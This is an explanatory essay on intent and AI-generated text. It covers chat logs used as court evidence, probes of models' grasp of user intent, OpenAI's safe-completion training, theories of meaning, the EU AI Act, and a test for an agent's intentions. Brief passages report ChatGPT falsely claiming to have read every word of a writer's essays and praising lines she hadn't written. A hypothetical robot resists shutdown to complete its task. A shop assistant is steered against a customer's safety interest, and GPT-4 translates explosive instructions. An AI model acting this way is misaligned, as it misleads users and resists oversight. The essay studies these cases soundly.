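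A person's later actions are often the best evidence of intent, because they can separate people who only asked about something from people who meant to do it. Two recent court cases show how much this evidence matters.

### Chat logs in court

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million, and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the two founders and the studio's chief executive in control and let Krafton dismiss them only for cause. By May 2025, one of Krafton's forecasts put the extra payment at $191.8 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had already overpaid and asked ChatGPT for help.

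Vice Chancellor Lori Will, the Delaware judge in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), wrote that ChatGPT first answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. It later produced a strategy in case the two sides failed to reach a deal, which included telling fans that quality came first, locking down the studio's publishing rights on the online game store Steam, and preparing materials for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month and then dismissed all three executives, saying that they intended to release a game too early. In court it dropped that reason and offered two others, which Will found were pretexts. She gave the studio's chief executive his job back and extended the period for earning the extra payment.

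The chats were convincing evidence of intent because Krafton's conduct matched them so closely. An executive who asked about a takeover only out of curiosity would be much less likely to then carry out the plan step by step. Kim's messages to colleagues were also evidence of intent. When one suggested that a takeover might be easier than negotiating, he replied "Set a date." Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, and the court learned of some exchanges from what he had told or forwarded to colleagues.

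But the chats were only part of the case. To justify the dismissals, Krafton had to prove that the executives had been intentionally dishonest, and it failed largely because they had been open with Krafton about their changed roles. The court also only had to decide whether a claim was more likely true than not.

The standard of proof is much higher in criminal cases. Jonathan Rinderknecht, a former Uber driver, stood trial twice in 2026 for lighting a fire in Los Angeles on 1 January 2025. Prosecutors said that it smouldered underground for six days and then became the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. AP's *Mistrial Declared After Jury Deadlocks In Arson Trial* (2026) reports that at the first trial they had no direct evidence that he started it. They argued that he wanted revenge on society, citing digital records such as his asking ChatGPT why he was so angry all the time. Bloomberg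 Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that jurors also heard that he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for images of a city engulfed in flames and floods months before the fire.

The jury split 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal. One of the ten told AP that there wasn't enough proof and doubted that the defendant should be responsible for everything that followed. Lawyers and academics interviewed for Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026) questioned whether the evidence about his use of AI affected the jurors as prosecutors had hoped. There are good reasons it might not have. Many people are angry about inequality and very few of them light fires, so his anger is weak evidence that he lit one. Investigators also reviewed thousands of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he used as a diary, so it isn't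 surprising that they found some disturbing ones.

The Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson case* (2026) reports that in the second trial, prosecutors put less emphasis on his resentment of the wealthy and more on laboratory tests of whether a lighter could have ignited the hillside vegetation. They also used location data and fire experts. The main ChatGPT evidence was now a question he asked while calling emergency services, which KTVU's *Palisade Fire retrial* (2026) quotes as "Are you at fault if a fire is lit because of your cigarettes?" He had recorded his phone's screen at the time, and prosecutors argued that he was creating an alibi. His lawyer, Steve Haney, told jurors not to decide the case on anything his client did "outside of the act of arson", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson retrial ends with conviction* (2026). On 20 November the jury convicted him on both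 counts.

We can't tell from the verdict how much the question about cigarettes mattered. The location data probably made any evidence of his intent more useful, because it narrowed the suspects from a whole city to the few people who could have been on the hillside around midnight. With so few suspects, even a modest likelihood ratio can make a difference.

### What a message asks for and what it is for

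Nobody disputes that the question about cigarettes was about a point of law, but his reason for asking it is less clear. Someone who had dropped a cigarette might use the same words to find out whether they were in trouble, and a bystander might use them out of curiosity. On the prosecutors' theory, he wanted a record of having asked and may not have needed an answer. A competent reader can usually work out what the writer of a message is asking for, but the writer's purpose may depend on facts that aren't in the message.

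What the sender wants the reader to understand lies between the literal request and the final purpose. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what she means by saying it. Somebody who writes "I finally finished my birdhouse" may want congratulations or advice, and a considerate reader can often tell which. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tested whether language models can also infer what the sender means, and whether they act on it.

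Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening shows whether the sender is proud of the work and wants recognition or is asking for blunt criticism. Kwon ran the messages through six open models from four families and recorded the hidden state just before each model would start its reply. A linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, then predicted the intent. Kwon trained the probe on seven of the eight pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth, so it couldn't rely on phrases it had seen in training.

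The probe reached 100% accuracy on all six models. A classifier that used only the words in the message scored 48%, which is no better than chance. In one of the models, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24, so the network seems to make the intent easier to read as it processes the message. The data-processing inequality applies to hidden states as well as outputs, so the network doesn't add information about the intent. That information was already in the wording, but simple word counts couldn't extract it from unfamiliar phrases.

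Kwon also tried messages that only imply what the sender wants. For example, one sender mentions that the object is a birthday present for their mother, and another that it is going in a portfolio. The probe identified the intent 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the classifier that used only words. Some of the probe's accuracy may reflect tone, because a birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio. When Kwon trained the probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, accuracy fell to between 63% and 83%, so the probe was much less reliable but wasn't just detecting warmth.

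Three of the six models often failed to act on the intent. When the sender wanted recognition, the two smaller Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B avoided unsolicited feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three avoided it 82% to 93% of the time. Explicitly stating what the sender wanted raised the smallest Qwen model's rate from 65% to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, apparently because the instruction prompted the model to offer help.

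To test whether the models could use the information, Kwon added a direction based on the probe to their hidden states while they wrote. This raised the three weaker models to between 85% and 98%. However, when messages asked for criticism, the same change reduced how often the two Qwen models gave it from about 80% to about 10%. Kwon argues that the direction represents the intent and, at this strength, overrides the explicit request. Kwon also found that it was almost unrelated to a separate direction for giving feedback. Still, a model that withholds criticism from somebody who asked for it isn't acting on that person's intent, so the evidence from the probe is stronger than the evidence that this intervention makes models honour what people mean.

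The messages were also artificial. Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, wrote them and decided which intent each one expressed, and the probe only had to choose between two options. More importantly, the senders wanted the model to understand them. Someone who means harm usually wants to hide it and may write exactly what an innocent person would write. In that case the prompt contains no information about which intent is behind it, so no probe could recover that intent from the hidden states.

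### Judging the output instead of the intent

Every company that decides which requests its model should answer faces this problem. OpenAI used to train its models mainly to comply or refuse depending on the request's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which focuses on whether the output is safe.

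Their main reason is that judgements of intent were brittle and changed with a request's phrasing. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material. Refusal also works badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, because it rules out a useful general answer that omits dangerous details.

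In the new approach, one grader scores each answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward in training is

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General advice that suggests where to find qualified help might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the general advice. The safety score depends on OpenAI's content policy. For requests about wrongdoing, the policy's test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action.

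Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 is more capable than o3 and differs from it in many other ways, so the new training may explain only part of the improvement. A cleaner test compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. There the new approach improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. It also raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale.

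The models' unsafe answers were usually less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the cleaner test, they rated 90% of the new model's answers and 87% of the old model's as safe. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%.

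These are OpenAI's own results, and most of the scores come from AI graders. The helpfulness scores from those graders count only safe answers, so if the two models gave safe answers to different prompts, the comparison is partly between different questions. A model assigned the intent labels from the prompt alone, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that intent is relatively subjective and that their classifier tended to label some dual-use prompts as malicious.

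A more basic objection is that a policy about outputs still involves assumptions about users' intentions, because whether an answer makes harm easier depends on who is likely to receive it. The policy makes these assumptions about everyone who might send the request instead of about one person. This seems reasonable when the evidence about any one person is as weak as in the bleach example, but it also denies information to honest users. GPT-5 declined to give the technical details for the pyrotechnic material and referred the user to manufacturers' data and professional standards. A licensed professional with a good reason to ask would have received the same answer.

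Other researchers want to keep a firm line between requests a model answers and those it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that preserves refusals but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. Like OpenAI's approach, it is meant to make refusals more useful, but it does not replace them with partial answers.

OpenAI also still considers intent. Under its policy, the model should refuse when a user clearly expresses a wish to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. In April 2026, after Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT over a shooting at Florida State University, the company said it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards for detecting harmful intent, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Court filings in the case against the accused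 gunman list more than 200 AI messages as evidence.

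## Whether a generated answer has a purpose of its own

Anyone who reads the bleach paragraph can see that it is a warning without knowing who asked for it or why, so it seems to have a purpose that doesn't depend on the user's intent. If a person had written it, we could say it was a warning because its author wanted to warn somebody. It isn't clear that a generated paragraph has such an author. The user wanted the text but didn't choose the words, and the model that produced them may not have wanted anything.

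### What a speaker means

In 1957 Grice proposed that a speaker's meaning something consists in her intending her audience to respond in some way, to recognise that she wants this response, and to respond partly because they recognise it. Suppose a mother wants her babysitter to be careful and leaves a news story about a chloramine poisoning where the babysitter will see it. The story would make the babysitter careful even if she never guessed who left it there. If the mother instead writes a note saying "Never mix these", she intends the babysitter to be careful partly because the note shows that the mother wants this. On Grice's account, the mother tells the babysitter something only when she writes the note.

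The purpose of a warning, on this view, is the response its speaker intends. If the model has no such intention, the bleach paragraph has no such purpose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a model's text doesn't even have a literal meaning. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs.
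2. Language models don't have those intentions and beliefs.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

### Why words might need intentions

Premise 1 is easiest to accept for ambiguous words. In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes a flying mammal is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, even though it is true on her listeners' interpretation. Her intention seems to determine which kind of bat her sentence was about. Pronouns raise the same problem. If the bleach paragraph says "Keep the bleach away from the ammonia. It gives off a harmful vapour," "it" could be either chemical.

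Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the premise to all words, starting from the fact that written words are only marks, which could in principle mean anything. Their meaning in English depends on conventions, which are arbitrary and differ between communities. People can communicate only if they settle on the same interpretation, so something has to determine which conventions apply on a given occasion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention does this. For example, a warning not to leave bleach "in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. But intention isn't enough by itself. A speaker in Toronto can't use "boot" to mean part of a car if she has no reason to think her audience will understand.

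Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the intentions this premise requires can be implicit, so it can hold even though few people think about conventions when they write a note. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

### Whether a model could have them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for premise 2. Software cuts text into tokens for efficiency, so the tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. Engineers can train a network of the same design on brain scans or proteins, and nothing in a language model's calculations marks the numbers as language. Training also rewards the prediction of tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. Finally, a person who hesitates between two phrasings is usually choosing between ways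 to say the same thing, whereas a model samples from tokens that can lead to quite different claims, such as "ammonia" and "vinegar" after "Never mix bleach with".

Some of these reasons are weak. The network starts with the same numbers for "bat" in every text, but attention then changes them according to the context. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) cites strong evidence that the resulting states distinguish different senses of a word. The point about prediction comes close to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy, because it treats the training objective as a full description of what the trained system does.

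But a network can distinguish two senses of a word without intending either, and Stone and Stojnić offer better reasons to doubt that chatbots have the intentions Grice described. Training rewards individual texts, and may not consistently favour those that convey a particular claim. The reward also reflects what many raters preferred rather than what the current reader believes. It is hard to see how such a reward could amount to wanting this reader to become careful because she recognises that the model wants her to.

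### Meaning supplied by the reader

If outputs are meaningless, something else must explain how people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose that readers supply the meaning. If an ant crawling through sand happened to trace "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by would automatically read it as a sentence, although she would agree that the ant hadn't said anything. She is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning. It can still be useful, because a reader who picks the interpretation that makes an answer relevant and likely to be true will often learn something.

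*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term linguistic pareidolia for a related habit of getting the impression of a mind from coherent or emotional language, just as people see faces in clouds. However, someone can take the bleach paragraph to be about bleach without imagining a mind behind it, so this habit can't fully explain why outputs seem meaningful.

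Even on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the paragraph could presumably become a real warning if the parent copied it onto a card for the babysitter, because the parent has the intentions that the model lacks.

### The reply that intentions aren't necessary

Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably don't have communicative intentions, but they reject premise 1. They argue that words don't need such intentions to be meaningful, whether they come from a person or a machine. Suppose someone in a trivia contest means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats". Her answer is false and she loses the point, although she never intended to say "rats". Or suppose a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse. If the nurse carries out a test, the nurse has followed the message as written.

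On this account, which word a speaker has used depends on which item was selected from her mental vocabulary and on that item's history. Speech production has several automatic stages, and any of them can go wrong without making the result meaningless. A language model also selects words it acquired from people's use of them, though by a different mechanism, so its words keep their ordinary meanings.

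The dispute is partly about what it takes to inherit a word's meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people can borrow the meaning of a name they know almost nothing about, but think this requires an intention to use the name as others do. They rely on Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. He isn't talking about the emperor, they argue, because he doesn't intend to. Stone and Stojnić reply that he has coined a new word with the same spelling. This would explain why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor and the aardvark at once.

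Stone and Stojnić also argue that rules of language settle what pronouns refer to. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though the sentence would make sense if "her" meant Thatcher. They say the parallel between the two clauses forces the pronoun to refer to Reagan, whatever the speaker intended. The argument relies on a delicate judgment about how the sentence sounds, and a rule about parallel clauses wouldn't determine which chemical "it" refers to in the bleach paragraph.

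The slips of the tongue are also less decisive than they look. The contestant who says "rats" still intends to speak English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this general intention determines which conventions apply. Stone and Stojnić's comparison with a chess program is more convincing. The program has no intention to follow the rules of chess, but its outputs are still chess moves. Its programmers intended it to play chess but did not choose its moves, just as a chatbot's designers intend it to write English but do not choose its sentences. A general intention like this may be enough for meaning, even if it is somebody else's.

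Their view also makes it easier to say what is wrong with a bad answer. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. The replies included a claim to be reading "every word" and praise for lines she hadn't written. To call the claim false, we have to take it to mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that it was false only on the meaning Guinzburg gave it. That position is possible but awkward if a parent might have read in a similar answer that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix.

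If Stone and Stojnić are right, the bleach paragraph is meaningful English. But a sentence can have a meaning without its usual purpose. "Never mix bleach and ammonia" means the same thing in a grammar exercise on adverbs, where its purpose isn't to warn anyone. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether a chatbot means anything by its sentences.

### Functions without intentions

Some things have a purpose that nobody intended. A heart is for pumping blood, even when it is too diseased to pump. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains this by the heart's history. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive long enough to reproduce. On her account, a thing's purpose is to do whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists.

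Millikan applies the same idea to language. People keep using a word or a grammatical form because speakers and hearers both benefit from the response it usually produces. The function of the imperative, for instance, is to produce compliance, even when the hearer ignores it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses this theory to argue that language models use words meaningfully. A model learned from a large record of people using words for their usual purposes, so those purposes help to explain why a word appears in its output, whereas they play no part in the shape of an ant's trail. Grindrod concedes that the purposes affect the output in an unusual way, through statistical analysis of past usage.

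On this theory, "Never mix bleach and ammonia" has the function of stopping people from mixing them, whether or not the model intends anything. This function is much closer to a purpose than a literal meaning is. But Grindrod applies the theory to words and grammatical forms, not to whole answers, and the imperatives in terrible advice also have the function of producing compliance. To say what the whole paragraph is for, we need a larger kind of text that it belongs to, perhaps safety warnings. Manufacturers keep printing safety warnings partly because they prevent accidents, and a model trained on thousands of them may produce another partly for that reason. The paragraph's function would then be to prevent accidents, even if a poisoner had requested it. He would be misusing a warning, like someone who reads a medicine label to find a fatal dose.

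The model's training might also give the paragraph a function, but training selects dispositions over millions of texts, and this paragraph wasn't one of them. Millikan's theory partly solves this problem. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, but the pattern still has the function of matching the background, because natural selection favoured the mechanism that produces such matches. A new answer could get its function from the model in the same way.

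The model's function is harder to identify. Pretraining favoured weights that predict the next token, which suggests the paragraph's purpose is to continue a text plausibly. Posttraining favoured answers that raters liked, which suggests its purpose is to please raters. Neither purpose is the same as keeping a child safe, although raters who care about safety will often prefer answers that do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argued in 2023 that posttraining can give a model functions that concern the world and not just text, for example when raters reward true answers. Grindrod finds this implausible because posttraining is a relatively small part of training, and models were already impressive without it. But where an ability came from doesn't settle what it is for. Sheepdogs inherited much of their speed from wolves, but breeders selected them for herding.

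Training may also explain how often something appears without explaining why it appears in a particular answer. Suppose that 20% of a model's bleach warnings mentioned fresh air before posttraining and 80% do now, and that posttraining never removed the advice from a warning that would otherwise have included it. A randomly chosen warning that mentions fresh air then has a 60/80, or 75%, chance of doing so because of posttraining, and a 25% chance that it would have done so anyway.

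### Purposes borrowed from people

Most tools get their purpose from the people who make or use them. For older programs, such as those that write a bank's form letters or turn weather data into a forecast, the designers decided what information the sentences should convey. Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody makes such decisions for a chatbot's sentences, so we can't infer what a particular answer is meant to convey from the designers' intentions.

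The parent who typed the request is a better candidate, but her intentions cover only part of the answer. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, distinguish three intentions a person can have in making a text. The parent has a type intention, to produce a warning, and a causal intention, to make the babysitter keep the bottles apart. She has no token intention, an intention to produce this particular wording, because she hasn't seen the wording when she types her request. The paragraph as a whole serves her purpose, but a stray line about swimming-pool chlorine doesn't get a purpose from her request. If she reads the paragraph, deletes that line and pins up the rest, she adopts the remaining words as her own.

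Borrowed purposes conflict when the developer and the user want different things. Suppose the shop's system prompt tells its assistant never to discourage customers from buying a product. A parent asks whether it would be safer to keep only one of the two cleaners at home, and the assistant replies that she can own both as long as she stores them on separate shelves. She wanted to know how best to protect her child, while the shop wanted to sell two bottles. The reply is successful marketing if its purpose comes from the shop, but if its purpose comes from the parent, it is safety advice that leaves out the safest option.

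OpenAI's ranking of its own rules, developers' instructions and users' requests determines which instruction the model should follow, but it doesn't resolve this conflict, because a model can follow the shop's instruction while the parent uses the reply for her own ends. It is more accurate to say that the reply has one purpose for the shop and another for the parent than to choose between them.

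Readers have purposes too, so we need to distinguish what a text is for from what people can do with it. Someone who means harm might learn from the parent's card on the cupboard which bottles to combine. If that made poisoning one of the card's purposes, every text would have as many purposes as it has readers, and nobody could misuse one. The traditional way to make the distinction is to ask what the author intended.

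### Judging a text without its author

In 1946 William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. They said that if a poet achieved what he intended, the poem itself shows it, but if he failed, critics have to look in letters or diaries for an intention that isn't in the poem. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine by whether it works.

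This approach is attractive for generated text because we can check whether the bleach paragraph names the right chemicals and gives sound advice without deciding whether the model intended anything. But Wimsatt and Beardsley made an exception for practical messages, which they thought succeed only if we correctly infer the intention behind them. A safety warning is a practical message, so their argument applies better to a generated poem than to the bleach warning.

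Other writers reply that even poems need an author. Rabanos and Spaić discuss an argument by the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash that a text alone can't establish which language it is in, so anyone who reads marks as English is assuming that somebody meant them as English. The literary critic Stanley Fish agrees that readers have to presume a purposeful author, but adds that this presumption gives them no guidance on how to interpret anything. The reply proves less than it seems to about generated text, because even if a reader has to presume an author to make sense of a paragraph, she can make just as much sense of it when the presumption is false.

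Legal institutions have more at stake than critics do, because many people think that a law gets its authority from somebody's decision to make it. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire act that the council had adopted. He had given it a 49-word prompt and hidden the draft's origin from his colleagues. According to Rabanos and Spaić, much of legal philosophy holds that a text can't become law without an author who intends it to. The philosopher Joseph Raz adds that interpreting legislation means looking for the lawmaker's intention. If these views are right and ChatGPT counts as the author, the act isn't law and judges have nothing to interpret.

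Rabanos and Spaić conclude that law doesn't need an author's intention. In their view, a text becomes law because it meets the legal system's requirements and people use it as law, and judges determine its content by choosing among its possible meanings. They imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules and lives by it. Somebody then discovers that cats produced the text by jumping on typewriters while a person collected the parts that made sense, and he announces that the tribe has no law. They think he is wrong, because the tribe's use of the book is enough to make it law.

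The Porto Alegre act is a less extreme case than the tribe's book, because the councillors did intend to pass it. The legal philosopher Francesca Poggi, whose work Rabanos and Spaić discuss, argues that legislators share at most an intention to approve a text, not an intention about what it means. A council can intend to approve anybody's draft, including a chatbot's. But if a judge wants to know what the drafter meant by an ambiguous phrase, the best evidence is a 49-word prompt that may not mention the subject.

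Institutions also need somebody to hold responsible for mistakes. In 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI models. One section attributed any errors to the bill's human authors, not the language model.

### The purpose a company declares

Regulators can rely on what a company has put in writing instead of searching for its private intentions. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The intended purpose helps determine how strictly the Act regulates a system. A system for screening job applicants generally falls under the Act's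 strict rules for high-risk uses, while a system for recommending cleaning products normally doesn't, even if both run on the same model.

The definition works reasonably well for the shop's assistant. If the shop's documents specify that the assistant is for advising customers about cleaning products, the bleach warning is within its intended purpose, but help with a poisoning is not. Providers of high-risk systems also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they can't avoid responsibility for a likely misuse just by leaving it out of the instructions.

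The concept of intended purpose fits a general-purpose model badly. Under the Act, a model is general-purpose largely because it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. To state the intended purpose of such a model, its provider would have to list almost everything that people do with text. That purpose would cover a parent's warning, a novelist's accident scene and a teacher's chemistry lesson equally well, so we couldn't use it to work out what any one of them is for.

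The Act deals with this partly by setting separate obligations for general-purpose models, and these obligations don't depend on a single declared use. Under Article 25, a company that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk also takes on a provider's duties. The declared purpose therefore usually comes from whoever puts the model to a specific use.

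Even a narrow declaration applies to the whole system, not to each answer. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. If the shop's assistant adds a line about swimming-pool chlorine, the shop's documents may show whether such advice is within the assistant's intended purpose, but they can't show why it added the line.

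## Testing whether a model acts for reasons

We can't tell from the shop's documents why its assistant added a line about swimming-pool chlorine, but the assistant might have had its own reason. The line's purpose would then have come from the model, not from the user, the shop or the training company. To look for such a reason, we first need to know what acting for a reason involves.

### What acting for a reason involves

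Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people act intentionally when a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to what they are doing, one used to ask for their reason and not just a cause. In her best-known example, a man is pumping poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people who live there. If he hadn't realised he was making the pump squeak, the question doesn't apply to the squeaking, and he isn't doing that intentionally.

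A chat assistant can also answer a series of "Why?" questions. It might reply that it mentioned fresh air so that the reader would stop breathing the vapour. But Anscombe thought people normally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves and working it out. A model's answers would need to come from something like this knowledge. How far anyone can trust the answers is a separate problem.

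Davidson required the desire and belief behind an action to cause it, because people often have reasons that they don't act on. A parent may want both to protect her child and to impress the babysitter. Either desire would make sense of the card on the cupboard door, but only the one that led her to write it was her reason. Davidson saw that the desire and belief also have to cause the action in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and is so horrified by the thought that he lets go by accident. To apply this account to a model, we would have to find internal states that work like desires and beliefs, and show how they produce the output.

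Daniel Dennett required much less. In his view, we can treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict its behaviour from that. If the predictions are reliable across many situations, the system really has those beliefs and desires. People predict a chess program's moves this way when they expect it to protect its queen.

These accounts call for different evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) considers both internal representations and dispositions to act. It argues that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. But a model could represent bleach and ammonia accurately without wanting anything, so we also need a test for intentions.

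### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intended an outcome of its action. The test compares the action with an alternative the agent could have chosen, assuming the alternative was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If the alternative would then have been just as good for the agent, the agent intended to cause the outcome.

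In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payment at 10 and the trouble and risk of starting a fire at -3. Starting the fire is then worth 7 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he were certain to receive the payment either way, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed either way, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. The law sometimes also counts almost certain side effects as intended, but Ward and colleagues exclude them from their definition.

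Their definition does count the steps an agent takes towards its goal as intended. A robot might resist being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. If it were guaranteed to stay on, it could fetch the coffee without resisting, so it intends to stay on. The agent's beliefs matter too. Ward and colleagues describe Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

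The simple definition fails when an agent has several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, look generous and pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 5 to her and the donation costs 8, so donating is worth 7. If she kept her money and was still guaranteed one of the benefits, that would be worth only 5, so by this definition she intended none of them. Ward and colleagues therefore allow the guarantee to cover a set of outcomes, provided that every outcome in the set is needed. Any two of the benefits are worth 10, which makes keeping the money at least as good as donating. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intended all three. She didn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it isn't needed in any set.

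The last refinement deals with chance. A spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to enter the minefield anyway, the spy didn't intentionally cause that. The guarantee should therefore apply only in the circumstances where it is needed. The full condition compares the agent's policy π, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, with an alternative policy π̂:

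E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as under π in circumstances W]

U is how good the result is for the agent, E is the average over chance, and Y is the set of guaranteed outcomes. Both Y and W must be minimal, meaning that nothing can be removed from either.

Nobody can directly observe what a language model values or believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behaviour. An investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. The researchers prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, however the investigator changes its situation, and keeps its original policy only when it is strictly better than the alternative.

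Programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, illustrate the behavioural version of the test. One program had learned to play on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the right, so it hadn't been going there just to get the coin. Another program had practised on levels with coins in many places. It stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so it intended to get the coin.

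### What happened with GPT-4

Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take the change in advice once help was guaranteed as evidence that GPT-4 intended to make him seek medical help.

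In another test, the system prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. This control shows that GPT-4 wasn't simply reacting to the name of any fruit.

Controls matter because adding almost any sentence to a prompt changes the next-token distribution at least slightly. If every such change counted as different behaviour, a model would seem to intend nearly everything. Ward and colleagues count only changes in meaning, which helps, but the heart-attack test has no control like the apple. For example, they could have added to the prompt that a neighbour was on the way, to see whether GPT-4 was responding to medical help or to company. Replies also vary with sampling, so comparing a hundred replies to each version would be better than comparing one.

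An investigator could test the bleach paragraph in the same way, by adding to the request that the babysitter already knows not to mix the two products. If the model still wrote the same warning, the aim of informing her would not be enough to explain it. The model might only have been trying to give the parent the text she asked for.

The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user also named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, because it stopped helping once the user's knowledge was guaranteed.

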